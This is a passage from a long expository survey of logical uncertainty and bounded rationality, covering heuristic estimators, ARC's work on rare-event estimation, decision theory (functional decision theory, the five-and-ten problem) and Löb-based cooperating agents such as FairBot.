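- The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y.
- For any proof that X is at least 0, there is an argument that keeps the estimate of X at or above 0.
- Irrelevant arguments change nothing.
- Repeating or reordering arguments changes nothing.
- If no argument connects X and Y, the estimate of XY is the product of their estimates.

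In 2022 they knew of no estimator with all six, though they did not prove that the six conflict. One simple candidate takes the midpoint between the best proved lower and upper bounds. For two obscure quantities A and B, each either 0 or 1, it gives one half to each of the four possible combinations, for a total of 2 instead of 1. Another treats every gate in a circuit as independent. In an example with three inputs, it estimates the chance that the circuit outputs 1 at about 0.47, but the correct value is 0.25 because two of the gates share an input. Their best attempt tracks selected correlations, but it sometimes produces probabilities below 0 or above 1.

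They do rule out a seventh property, that a valid argument never makes an estimate worse. Let A, B and C each be 1 or −1, with no argument favoring either value. The estimate of A + B + C is 0. A proof that A = 1 should raise the estimate to 1, but if B and C are both −1, the sum is −1 and the error has grown from 1 to 2. Someone who chooses which arguments to present can deliberately make an estimate worse, much as a troll can with a Bayesian mathematician.

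A heuristic estimator would accept a good argument, such as the one about twin primes, the first time it was given one. A logical inductor would give weight to such arguments only after many of their predictions had succeeded. Christiano and colleagues want an estimator that accepts convincing arguments and rejects spurious ones, but they have no definition of "spurious".

### Competing with sampling

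*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. This is close to Kosoy's condition that no efficient program can find a pattern in the errors. Both this paper and the 2022 paper by Christiano, Neyman and Xu come from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which is mainly interested in neural networks. These are usually too complicated for anyone to prove much about.

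In 2025 ARC adopted a more concrete goal. Its November update, *Competing with sampling*, describes the goal as understanding a network's outputs better than random sampling can. Sampling means running the network on random inputs and averaging the results. It is hard to beat for ordinary averages but impractical for very rare events. Christiano and colleagues had noted that distinguishing a probability of 2^−256 from one of 2^−512 would take about 2^256 samples.

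ARC's guiding conjecture is the matching sampling principle. *Low probability estimation*, a talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, explains that if sampling can estimate a quantity, an algorithm that works through the network's structure should be able to estimate it at least as well. ARC hopes eventually to estimate how often an AI model would cause a catastrophe and to train the model until the estimate is acceptably low, but its work so far concerns much simpler cases. By May 2026, ARC had fairly general methods for estimating averages of random products that were competitive with sampling, and it had started a public contest to improve its estimates for small networks with random weights.

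The new goal gives ARC a numerical test that the 2022 project lacked, since anyone can compare an estimate's error with that of sampling. But the test only works for quantities that one can sample, so it can't directly check an estimate for a sentence like the twin prime conjecture.

### How well the heuristics have done

For such sentences, the main evidence is the history of mathematics. Christiano and colleagues randomly sampled Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory. They estimated that they could find a convincing argument from independence for more than 75% of them, though they warn that they were judging their own arguments.

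In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that no fourth power is the sum of three others. The independence heuristic predicts infinitely many exceptions, very thinly spread. Noam Elkies found one in 1988, and the smallest is 95800⁴ + 217519⁴ + 414560⁴ = 422481⁴. Fermat's equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions when n is 4 or more, and the same heuristic gives a 2.8% chance of one when n = 4 and much less for each larger n.

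The estimate fails badly for n = 3. It predicts about three solutions among numbers up to a million and infinitely many in all, but there are none. Finding none up to a million is only mildly surprising, since the estimate gives that a probability of about 5%. The estimate fails because solutions depend on one another. A formula turns any solution into a larger one, and every large solution comes from a smaller one through this formula, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all. Mathematicians knew the formula centuries before Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem in the 1990s. An estimator given this argument would lower its probability that a solution exists from 1 to 0.

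Smaller failures of independence are common. If divisibility by each prime below 1,000 were independent, a number just below a million would have a 0.081 probability of being divisible by none of them, but the true probability is 0.072. One reason is that a number below a million cannot have three prime factors above 100. Christiano and colleagues conjecture, though they do not expect anyone to prove it, that failures like these always have a reason someone could find, so that no general truth of mathematics is a pure coincidence.

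### The multiplication bound

A different type of belief, about the fewest steps a calculation needs, failed recently. The school method for multiplying two n-digit numbers takes about n² steps. In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen conjectured that the best possible method takes about n log n, and David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven found a method that achieves this in 2019. In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm that takes very slightly fewer steps. Aaronson discussed the result that month in a blog post called "The Mathocalypse", and Harvey wrote in a note on the algorithm the same month that the old bound had been widely believed to be optimal.

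A single failed conjecture is poor evidence that mathematicians are too confident in their conjectures. Suppose a mathematician has a credence of 0.95 in each of 200 conjectures. If she is well calibrated, about ten of them are false, and finding one of those does not show that she is overconfident. If a critic had picked a conjecture at random beforehand and it had failed, that would be some evidence of overconfidence, because the failure would be four times as likely if only 80% of her conjectures were true as if 95% were. But people are discussing the multiplication bound because it failed. To judge mathematicians' confidence, one would need to know how many equally confident beliefs have turned out to be true.

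The failure counts against beliefs that rest on similar evidence. The multiplication bound was believed mainly because the best known methods took n log n steps and decades of searching had found nothing faster, whereas the case for infinitely many twin primes comes from the structure of the primes. Evidence from a failed search is only as good as the search, and AI systems can now search much further. Other conjectures that a known algorithm is the best possible should therefore all become somewhat less credible, especially those that a tiny improvement would refute.

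The belief in one-way functions also rests largely on failed searches, and Kosoy's example of a credence of one half depends on that belief. A slightly faster way to multiply, like the one OpenAI found, does not threaten it directly. To refute it, someone would have to show that every function that is easy to compute is also easy to reverse, which would be a far greater improvement.

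## The view that the question is how much to think

Someone betting on whether a number near a million is prime can divide it by three small primes, by 25 primes, or by all 168 primes below 1,000. The theory of estimation describes how good her credence can be after a given amount of work, but not how much work she should do. If the bet is for ten cents, even 25 divisions are probably not worth the effort.

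Some economists and computer scientists think the basic question is how much to think. People need credences to act, and thinking is itself an action that takes time and effort. On this view, a theory of rational choice should include "think for another minute" among a person's options and specify when it stops being the best one.

In 1967, Savage asked whether standard decision theory could be amended to count the cost of thinking, "or would that entail paradox?" The theory assumes logical omniscience, so it requires someone who bets on a remote digit of pi to compute that digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. *How to Decide How to Decide How to...* (Lipman 1991) uses Savage's passage as an epigraph.

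### The price of a digit

Suppose the prize for naming the digit is $10. A guess has one chance in ten of being right, so guessing is worth $1. Computing the digit is worth $10 − c, where c is the cost of the computation, so she should compute it if c is less than $9. The thousandth digit costs almost nothing to compute on a laptop, so she should compute it. No budget is large enough to compute the digit in place 10^100, so she should guess that one.

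This calculation departs from the standard theory. Guessing is worth $1 because the agent has a credence of one tenth in each digit. A coherent agent would already be certain of the correct digit, so her guess would be worth $10 and computing would be worth nothing to her. Deciding how much to think therefore still requires credences in unproved statements.

The calculation also took the cost as known. Suppose the computation costs either $2 or $20, with equal probability. The average is $11, so she should guess. But if she could first find out the cost, she would compute if it was $2, for a profit of $8, and guess if it was $20, for a profit of $1. Her average profit would be $4.50, so finding out is worth up to $3.50. Now suppose the fee for finding out is either $1 or $8, with equal probability. The average fee is $4.50, which is more than finding out is worth. Learning the fee first would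 be worth up to $1.25, but she may not know what that would cost either.

Lipman asks why economists should assume that people choose their methods of deciding perfectly, if people choose actions imperfectly because choosing better takes effort. Adding the choice of method to a model raises the same question about how people make that choice. Thorstad (2022) calls this the regress problem and counts it as one of two paradoxes of bounded rationality.

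In the example, the stakes fall from $9 to $3.50 to $1.25. They can never grow from one level to the next, because advice about a step is worth no more than the step could gain. A sensible person will soon stop. But each of those figures came from a further calculation, with further probabilities, and she can't know at which level to stop without calculating more.

### Rules for stopping

The economist Herbert Simon proposed in 1955 that people satisfice, meaning they set an aspiration level and take the first option that reaches it. A woman selling her house might accept the first offer of at least $280,000 without trying to find the best buyer in the city.

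Satisficing requires her to recognize a good enough option when she sees one, and to have a suitable aspiration level already. She can't do the first with the digit of pi, because she can't tell whether 7 is the winning answer without computing the digit. The second brings back the regress if the level has to be a good one. If offers are equally likely to fall anywhere between $200,000 and $300,000, and waiting for each one costs $2,000, the best level is $280,000, but she needs those figures and some algebra to find it. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), credit Simon's approach with describing how people and firms decide, but say that it never became a general method for deciding well.

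In 1971, I. J. Good distinguished type I rationality, which is ordinary maximization of expected utility, from type II rationality, which also subtracts the utility lost by deliberating. Russell and Subramanian interpret type II rationality as requiring an agent to find the best combination of deliberation and action for each decision. A chess program deliberates by examining positions that could arise from each move. Under a time limit, a type II rational program would examine whichever positions led it to the best move it could find in time. Working out which positions those are may be harder than the chess problem itself, so the program would have to know in advance, or learn without extra computation, how useful each line of thought would be. Good suggested a simple rule for chess that was nearly practical but far from optimal.

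Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned the idea into a quantity that a program can estimate. In their 1991 book *Do the Right Thing*, the value of a computation is roughly

the expected utility of the action chosen after it − the expected utility of the action chosen without it − the cost of the time.

Suppose a chess program rates move A at 0.60 and move B at 0.50, and a deeper look at B will change B's rating to 0.80 or 0.20 with equal probability. Half the time the program will switch to B and get 0.80, and otherwise it will stay with A and get 0.60. The average is 0.70, so the deeper look is worth 0.10 before subtracting the value of the time it takes. A look that could only move B's rating to 0.55 or 0.45 is worth nothing, because the program would play A in either case.

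*Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3* (Liu 1999), which summarizes part of the book, lists two of the book's assumptions: the agent knows what outcome each action will have, but not the utility of each outcome. The agent also needs probabilities for how its own ratings will change. In the example, before doing the work that changes B's rating, it has to know that the rating will move to 0.80 or 0.20.

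Programs usually apply the formula to one computation at a time, which keeps the regress short but can make them stop too early. Suppose the bet is on whether the sum of two remote digits of pi is even. Computing either digit alone leaves the chance at one half, so neither computation has any value by itself, but computing both settles the bet. Russell and Subramanian accept that such shortcuts work well in practice, but see no reason to think they are optimal in any sense.

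### Following the regress to its end

Lipman lets the regress continue. In his example, a person chooses between $100 and a bet that pays nothing if a given 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. She could also try to test the number first, so Lipman adds every procedure for doing that to her options. She may be unsure how long those procedures take or whether her calculator can run them, and she could buy a book of algorithms to help her choose one. So he also adds the ways of choosing a procedure, then the ways of choosing among those, and so on.

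Lipman asks whether this process ever reaches a fixed point, a set of options that already includes every way of resolving the person's uncertainty about the options in it. An infinite sequence of levels 1, 2, 3 and so on is generally not enough, because a procedure that might use one computation from every level belongs to none of them and becomes available only after them all. He continues the sequence beyond the first infinity and proves that the set of options eventually stops growing if there is some limit, possibly infinite, on how many aspects of the person's uncertainty one computation can address.

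At the fixed point there are no further options to add, and Lipman argues that the person must choose whichever option seems best to her. The economist, not the person, works through the infinitely many levels, to show that a model can assume she chooses her method optimally without assuming away the limits on her reasoning.

This answers the charge of inconsistency, which may be all Savage's worry about paradox requires, but it gives the person very little help. The proof doesn't construct the final set of options, and it assumes she has some view of how good each of them is. Lipman puts almost no restriction on those views, and neither did Hacking, who answered Savage by letting people leave open possibilities that more thought would exclude. If someone picks the 500-digit number at random, the chance that it is prime is about 1 in 1,150, and the uncertain sum is worth nearly $200. A person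 who feels sure that the number is prime, and takes the $100 without thinking further, still chooses optimally in Lipman's sense.

### Choosing a program instead of an action

Russell and Subramanian avoid the regress by changing what one optimizes. Their subject is an agent consisting of a machine M and a program l that runs on it. Each possible environment E has a probability p(E), and V(l, M, E) is the utility of everything that happens when the program runs in that environment. The agent has bounded optimality if its program maximizes

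the sum, over all environments E, of p(E) × V(l, M, E),

among all the programs that M can run. The program doesn't have to find the best action, or the best way of looking for one. It only has to do at least as well overall as any other program on the same machine.

An agent can meet this standard because some program always has the highest score or ties for it. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold any of 2^(2^26) programs, a number with about 20 million digits. At least one of these has the best expected results against human grandmasters under tournament rules, though Russell and Subramanian do not identify which.

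They do find the best program for a much simpler machine, one that sorts mail. It has a few rules for reading an address, and slower rules are more accurate. When the next letter arrives, the machine acts on the best rule it has finished. Suppose it has three rules, with qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds. If the next letter always arrives after six seconds, the machine should run the 5-second rule. If there is no deadline but each second costs 0.05, it should run the 7-second rule, for a net value of 0.7 − 0.35 = 0.35. If the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten seconds, some of the possible programs score as follows:

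| Program | Expected value |
|---|---|
| 2-second rule only | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 |
| 5-second rule only | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| 7-second rule only | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 |
| 2-second rule, then 5-second rule | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25 |

The machine never considers how long to think, because the designer has already settled that. She has to know the rules' qualities, their running times and the distribution of deadlines. Russell and Subramanian show that she can learn some of this from practice runs. If she finds rules within 0.01 of the best available and estimates their qualities to within 0.01, the resulting program falls short of the optimum by at most 0.03. They leave learning the running times and deadlines for later work.

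She can also do without knowing the deadline if she uses a faster machine. Her program first runs the best program for a one-second deadline, then the best ones for two seconds, four seconds, eight seconds and so on, until a signal stops it. For a deadline of t seconds, the first run designed for at least that long has a limit of less than 2t seconds, and all the runs up to and including it take less than 4t seconds in total on the original machine. On a machine four times as fast, they finish before the deadline. Her program therefore does at least as well as one designed for that deadline on the original machine.

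### Machines with a price

*Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2013) models an agent that itself chooses a program, or Turing machine. The agent's utility depends on the result and is reduced by the program's complexity, such as its running time or the difficulty of thinking of it. In the main example, an agent sees a number and has to say whether it is prime. A correct answer earns $1,000, a wrong one loses $1,000, and passing earns $1.

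Once the agent has seen the number, the best program is one that immediately prints the right answer, but the agent doesn't know which one that is. Halpern and colleagues represent this ignorance by including impossible worlds among the states, such as ones in which a composite number is prime or a program stops at a time when it doesn't. The agent assigns probabilities to these states and picks the program with the highest expected utility after a penalty for computation.

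In the model, information can have value even when the standard theory treats it as worthless. Suppose a safe holds a secret number between 1 and 1,000 that is worth $1 million, and its combination has 40 binary digits. Learning the first 20 digits reveals nothing about the secret, but it cuts the number of combinations left to try from about 1.1 trillion to about a million. At one combination per second, trying them all would take 12 days instead of 35,000 years.

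Halpern and colleagues also use the effort of thinking to explain why people give too much weight to first impressions. Suppose someone earns $1 for guessing a hidden coin toss, each available clue is right 70% of the time, and taking in a clue requires effort she values at 10 cents. The first clue raises her chance of being right from 50% to 70%, which is worth 20 cents. A second clue can't improve her guess by itself, since if it disagrees with the first she is back to even odds, and the chance that a third would help is too small to justify the effort of taking in both. She should therefore stop after one clue, and someone whose first clue points the other way will reach the opposite conclusion.

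All of this assumes that the agent has probabilities for what each program will output and how long it will take, and that calculating with them takes no resources. *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014), earlier work by Halpern and Pass, acknowledges that its agents understand what resources every machine uses and that working out probabilities may itself take significant computation. The research agenda *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) objects that an agent with limited resources must use some of them to keep its probabilities coherent. The objection becomes more serious as the number of states grows.

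The model also places no constraints on the agent's probabilities. Halpern and colleagues expect many people to pass on all but the easiest numbers. But a random number near 2^40 has only about a 3.6% chance of being prime, so answering "not prime" without thinking has an expected value of about $928. A person who passes has made a poor estimate, and changing the penalty for computation will not correct that estimate.

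### Bounded inductive rationality

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, study an agent that faces an endless series of decisions and learns from the results, instead of advising an agent about a single decision. In each round the agent sees a finite set of options, picks one, estimates the reward it will get, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory never refers to the reward that another option would have brought.

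The agent can draw on a list of hypotheses, which are programs that, like the agent, name an option and a reward in every round. Oesterheld and colleagues call these the hypothesis's recommendation and its promise. An agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent (BRIA) if it meets two conditions.

- **No lasting overestimation.** The average of (estimate − reward) over the first T rounds must not stay above any positive number as T grows.
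- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have tested it by following its recommendation, again and again. The hypothesis's record, which is the sum of (reward − promise) over those tests, must fall toward minus infinity over the rounds in which the agent rejects it.

An agent may therefore ignore a hypothesis that predicts a higher reward than the agent expects only if it has good evidence that the hypothesis's predictions fail. Neither condition is enough alone. An agent could avoid overestimation by expecting nothing and choosing badly, but then even modest hypotheses would predict more reward than it expects, and their predictions would hold.

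Suppose that in each round the agent can take a sure payment x, which varies, or a bet that pays 1 if a new remote binary digit of pi is 1 and nothing otherwise. The hypothesis "take x, and expect x" is always exactly right, so its record stays at zero, and from some round on the agent's estimate must be at least x. The hypothesis "take the bet, and expect 0.49" earns 0.5 on average if the digits are unpredictable. Its record then rises by about 0.01 per test, so the agent can't keep rejecting it. The same is true if 0.49 is replaced by any other number below 0.5.

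The agent's estimates must therefore approach at least the larger of x and 0.5, and since it is not allowed to overestimate, it must earn that much on average. It can do this only by taking the sure payment when x is above 0.5 and the bet when x is below it, in all but a vanishing share of rounds. A hypothesis that values the bet at 0.9 overestimates the payoff by about 0.4 per test on average, so the agent may reject it.

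The promises make the tests fair. If an agent simply compared the average rewards of two policies, and happened to try the better policy mostly in rounds where every option was poor, the better policy would look worse. A promise can vary with how good the options are in each round, so the agent judges a hypothesis only on its promises for the rounds in which it was tested.

#### How to build one

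Oesterheld and colleagues prove that BRIAs exist by constructing one from an auction, similar to the market in logical induction. In each round, every hypothesis bids its promise or its account balance, whichever is smaller. The agent follows the highest bidder and uses the winning bid as its estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward. Each hypothesis also gets a small allowance, for example 1/(n × i²) for hypothesis i in round n.

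A hypothesis that promises too much loses money and can no longer outbid the others. Each hypothesis's allowances add up to infinity over time, so it can always save up for another test. But the total paid out per round shrinks toward zero, and the agent's total overestimation cannot exceed the total allowances paid so far. With this formula, that total is about 24 after a million rounds, or 0.000024 per round on average.

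However, hypotheses far down the list must wait a long time to win a test. If rivals are bidding 0.4, hypothesis number 100 needs a balance above 0.4 to win its first test, which takes more than 10^1,700 rounds with these allowances. Allowances that shrink only as 1/√n reduce the wait to about four million rounds, but they raise the bound on the average overestimate after a million rounds to about 0.003.

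Except in trivial cases, the agent needs more computing time than the hypotheses it tests, but only slightly more. If it had the same amount, one of the hypotheses could calculate the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never test that hypothesis, so it would violate the coverage condition.

#### Pseudorandom payoffs and games

The digits of pi illustrate a general theorem. If an option's payoffs look random, with known averages, to every method that runs within a BRIA's time limit, then the BRIA's long-run average reward is at least as high as that option's. By a similar theorem, if one option in each round guarantees a certain reward, and a fast program can identify that option and its guarantee, the BRIA will earn at least that much on average. If a BRIA can always decline to trade, no one can keep extracting money from it.

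The second theorem covers a case in which the standard theory contradicts itself. One option gives a certain reward of 0.5. The other gives 1 if the agent's program picks the first option in this decision, and 0 otherwise. A logically omniscient agent would know its own choice. If it chose the first option, the second would be worth 1, and if it chose the second, that option would be worth 0. Either way the other option would be better, so an agent that knows its own choice cannot always take the better option. A BRIA learns to take the 0.5, because the second option gives 0 whenever the agent picks it.

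Games between two BRIAs are similar, since each player's reward depends on what the other does. Consider a prisoner's dilemma in which both players get 0.6 if they cooperate and 0.2 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0.9 and the other player gets 0. A player can guarantee itself 0.2 by defecting. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every BRIA earns at least its guaranteed amount in the long run. They also prove that for any pattern of play that gives both players more than this amount, there are two BRIAs whose play comes arbitrarily close to it. Permanent cooperation is one such pattern, so two BRIAs can come arbitrarily close to it even though each aims only at its reward in the current round.

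In the proof, both agents cooperate in almost every round and test hypotheses only in occasional special rounds. When one agent tests a hypothesis, the other defects. The hypothesis "defect, and expect 0.9" would be right about a partner who cooperates, but in these tests defecting earns 0.2 instead of the predicted 0.9, so the hypothesis ends up with a very poor record. The theorem therefore shows that cooperation is compatible with the criterion, but not that two such agents would come to cooperate. It also exposes a weakness in the coverage condition, which lets an agent reject a hypothesis because of tests held in unrepresentative rounds.

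### Two kinds of guarantee

A bounded-optimal program has the best possible expected performance on its machine, from its first decision onward. But this guarantee holds only for a given distribution of environments, and in most cases nobody knows how to find the program. Oesterheld and colleagues provide an explicit algorithm that works for any series of decisions, but they guarantee nothing about its performance on any finite part of the series. They argue that no theory could determine how best to spend ten hours of computing on an arbitrary problem, or at what odds to bet on Goldbach's conjecture. A BRIA must learn to bet at even odds on remote binary digits of pi, but it may start with any odds.

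This theory wouldn't help Savage's bettor if she bet only once, but it would deal with the regress if such bets came up repeatedly. Suppose the agent can either guess the digit or compute it, and the reward is the prize minus the cost, as a fraction of $10. A hypothesis that recommends computing whenever the cost is below $9 will keep its promises, and the agent will come to follow it. The agent doesn't need a further theory of how long to deliberate about deliberating, because it judges rules for thinking by their results.

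### Does the designer have to be omniscient?

Bounded optimality seems to require logical omniscience of the designer instead of the agent. To pick the best of 2^(2^26) chess programs, the designer would have to know how each one plays, which is a fact about the outputs of a known program. Oesterheld and colleagues say that this approach moves the decision from the agent to its design, and that the designer's problem is generally hard.

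Russell and Subramanian can reply that the best program can be well defined without a method for finding it. There is a shortest route through a thousand cities even if nobody can find it, and we can still say that one route is shorter than another. Bounded optimality likewise defines what makes one program better than another for a given machine, so a designer can compare programs without knowing the best one. For example, about 10,000 trial runs are enough to estimate a program's success rate to within one percentage point.

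Trial runs work because the designer cares about average performance over many situations. If she cares only about the 10^100th digit of pi, she cannot learn from tests on other digits which of the ten programs that just print a digit is best. She needs a credence for the same reason Savage's bettor does. The objection therefore refutes the claim that choosing programs instead of actions eliminates logical uncertainty, but it does not undermine bounded optimality as a standard for judging programs.

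The designer may also face the paradox that she was meant to spare the agent. Bounded optimality can handle the offer of a certain 0.5 when it is made to the agent, since a program that takes it earns 0.5 and a program that refuses it earns nothing. But suppose someone makes the offer to the designer. She gets 0.5 for installing program A, while program B earns 1 if an accurate prediction says that she will install A, and 0 otherwise. If she is omniscient and always installs the better program, her choice is contradictory in the same way the agent's was, and handing it to a designer of designers would repeat the problem.

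## The view that it belongs to decision theory

An agent betting on a remote digit of pi can treat the digit as fixed when deciding whether to buy a ticket. The designer choosing between programs A and B can't treat the prediction that determines her payoff as fixed, because it is a prediction of her own choice. Some researchers think this is the hardest part of logical uncertainty. In their view, an agent could have excellent credences in every theorem and still not know how to choose, because choosing requires asking what would happen if it did things it will not do.

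A deterministic program can give only one output on a given input, so its other options are mathematically impossible, just as a different sum for 6288 + 1048 is. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) argues that two standard versions of decision theory cannot describe an ideal decision procedure, and recommends research on logical counterfactuals. These are claims about what would be so if a false mathematical statement were true, such as the statement that a program gives an output it does not give.

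### A prisoner's dilemma against a copy

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, start from a game between an agent and her perfect psychological twin. The two sit in separate rooms, cannot communicate, and know that they reason in the same way. The agent's winnings are as follows:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

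Causal decision theory evaluates an action by what it would cause. The agent's choice has no effect on her twin's, and she gets $1,000 more by defecting whichever option her twin chooses, so she defects. Her twin reasons the same way, and each gets $1,000.

But if both run the same deterministic program on the same input, they can only end up in the top left or bottom right cell. The agent decided to defect by comparing two cells in the same column, one of which is always impossible. To compare the two possible cells, she has to work out what else would be true if her program gave the other output, including that her twin's program would give it too.

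She could also conclude from correlation that she should cooperate. Evidential decision theory recommends this because it rates an action by how good it would be to learn that one had taken it. But some correlations should not affect a choice. In a standard example, a lesion makes people love smoking and usually gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. An evidential agent refuses to smoke because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion, even though refusing can't remove it.

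Yudkowsky and Soares therefore look for a relation broader than causation and narrower than correlation, which they call subjunctive dependence. If working calculators in Paris and Tokyo both add 6288 and 1048, both show 7336, because both answers depend on the same sum. If both calculators also happen to be pink, their colors are not connected in this way, because buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the color of the one in Tokyo.

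The twin does not have to be an exact copy. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take only a closed box, or take both it and an open box containing $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time puts $1 million in the closed box if she expects the agent to take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. If the prediction depends on the agent's decision procedure, taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

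### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares turn this reasoning into a formula:

FDT(P, G, x) = the action a that maximizes E[V | do("FDT(P, G, x)" = a)].

- P is the agent's probability distribution. It covers mathematical facts as well as empirical ones, so it includes a variable for the value of 6288 + 1048.
- G is a graph whose arrows show which variables would change if another one did.
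- x is what the agent has observed.
- a is one of a finite set of available actions.
- V is the utility of the outcome, and E is its expected value.
- "FDT(P, G, x)", in quotation marks, is the variable in the agent's own model that stands for the output of this very calculation. The agent can have a name for the output without knowing what it is.
- do is an operation from Judea Pearl's work on causation. It sets a variable to a chosen value, recalculates everything that the arrows lead to from there, and leaves the rest alone.

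In the game against the twin, arrows lead from the agent's variable to both players' actions. Setting this variable to "cooperate" gives $1,000,000 and setting it to "defect" gives $1,000, so the agent cooperates. The formula for causal decision theory is almost the same, but its do operation acts on a variable for the agent's physical action, which has no arrow to the twin's action.

Yudkowsky and Soares's theory depends heavily on a graph that correctly shows how changing a logical variable affects the others, but they admit that "it is not yet clear how to construct such a thing". They are also unsure whether such a graph can be built within Pearl's framework, and they call this question perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Pearl explained how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment, but no one has done the same for logical arrows. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*,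 Levinstein and Soares likewise say that a full specification needs a theory of logical counterfactuals and a theory of when two algorithms are similar.

Even a perfect graph would leave some decisions open. *FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma* (loops, 2026) describes 1,000 identical deterministic agents who can each pay $1 to volunteer. If anyone volunteers, everyone who didn't gets $1 million. Since the agents all act alike, they either all lose $1 or all get nothing, so none should volunteer. If each agent has a serial number, the formula as written picks an action for an agent who already knows her number, and loops thinks that agent would still not volunteer. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that picks a policy, a rule from observations to actions. The policy "number 1 volunteers and nobody else does" is worth about $999,000 per agent on average, but 999 other policies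 are worth the same, and the theory does not specify how to break the tie.

### The five-and-ten problem

Ordinary logical implication is a poor substitute for the graph because "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. An agent using it would prove sentences of the form "if I do this, I get that" and choose the action with the best result. *Embedded Agency* shows how this goes wrong in a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, written as two short programs that can refer to each other's code.

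The universe program outputs 5 if the agent outputs 5, and 10 if the agent outputs 10. The agent spends a long time searching for a proof of some sentence of the form "if the agent outputs 5, the universe outputs x, and if the agent outputs 10, the universe outputs y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it outputs 5. Otherwise it outputs 10. It seems that no proof with x greater than y should exist, so the agent should output 10.

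There is one, however, and it depends on a theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955. For any sentence S, if PA proves "if S is provable in PA, then S is true", then PA proves S. PA therefore proves that implication only for sentences it can prove anyway, which, if PA is consistent, is not all of them. The proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then S". If L is provable, PA can also prove that L is provable, and S follows from the two. PA can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves that if L is provable, S is provable. By assumption, PA also proves that if S is provable, S is true. PA therefore proves "if L is provable, then S", which is equivalent to L, so it proves L. Since L is provable, PA can prove that it is, and S follows.

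Now let S be the sentence "if the agent outputs 5, so does the universe, and if the agent outputs 10, the universe outputs 0". PA can reason as follows:

1. Suppose S is provable. The agent's search will then find a proof of S or of another sentence that ranks 5 above 10, and the agent will output 5.
2. The universe will then output 5, so the first half of S is true.
3. The agent will not output 10, so the second half is true as well, because its "if" clause is false.
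4. Therefore, if S is provable, S is true.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves S. An agent that searches for long enough finds the proof and takes the $5. (Since the search has a time limit, the argument strictly needs a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length.)

The agent has made no logical mistake. In the logician's sense, the statement "if the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing" is true because the agent doesn't take the $10. The statement "if the agent takes the $10, it gets a million dollars" is true for the same reason. Further thought won't help, because the proof is valid and the agent's own choice makes its conclusion true.

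### Repairs to the proof search

This agent treats the two bills differently, since it needs a proof to take the $5 but takes the $10 by default. A fairer agent would look at short proofs first and act on the first one that gives a value for both bills. With the simple universe program, it is very easy to prove that each bill is worth its face value, so the fairer agent takes the $10. But *Embedded Agency* points out that this fix depends on the universe being easy to analyze. Suppose a more complicated universe program always gives the same payoffs as the simple one. The genuine proof must then work through the complications, while the spurious proof bypasses them and hardly gets longer. Once the spurious proof is the shorter one, the agent may take the $5 again.

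Another repair, known as the chicken rule, makes the agent take any action as soon as it proves that it won't take that action. This blocks the third step of the argument. PA can no longer conclude that the agent won't output 10, because the agent would output 10 if it found a proof that it won't. Such a proof would make PA inconsistent, but PA can't rule one out because it can't prove its own consistency. The rule keeps the agent from knowing its choice too early, but doesn't give it an account of what would follow from each choice.

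Löb's theorem can also help agents that reason by proof. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes a program called FairBot, which plays the prisoner's dilemma after reading its opponent's source code and cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. PA proves that if "both cooperate" is provable, both will find the proof and cooperate, so by Löb's theorem, "both cooperate" is provable. Andrew Critch adapted the argument to programs that search only proofs of up to k symbols, and two copies of such a program cooperate if k is large enough. Finding an explicit value for k is still an open problem.

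FairBot avoids the five-and-ten problem because it follows a fixed rule and never evaluates what would happen if it defected. For the same reason, it cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, although it would do better by defecting.

In late November 2026, transhumanist_atom_understander, in *From modal agents to simultaneous proof search*, tried to remove the default action with an agent that searches for proofs of "I should cooperate" and "I should defect" at the same time and acts on whichever it finds first. The first attempt, modeled on FairBot, failed because the program could find a proof that it should defect only if PA was inconsistent, so in practice it either cooperated or ran forever.

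The follow-up, *Cooperation with simultaneous proof search* (3 December 2026), describes a program that does reach both verdicts. Roughly, it cooperates if it can prove that there is a proof of its opponent's cooperation, and defects if it can prove that a proof of the opponent's defection comes before any proof of its own. It cooperates with a copy of itself and defects against a program that always defects, but like FairBot it fails to exploit one that always cooperates. The two conditions were found by brute-force search, and transhumanist_atom_understander says there is no rationale for them yet. The method can therefore replace the default action, but the five-and-ten problem requires deriving the meaning of "I should" from the agent's payoffs, and nobody has done that yet.

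### Conditioning on one's own output

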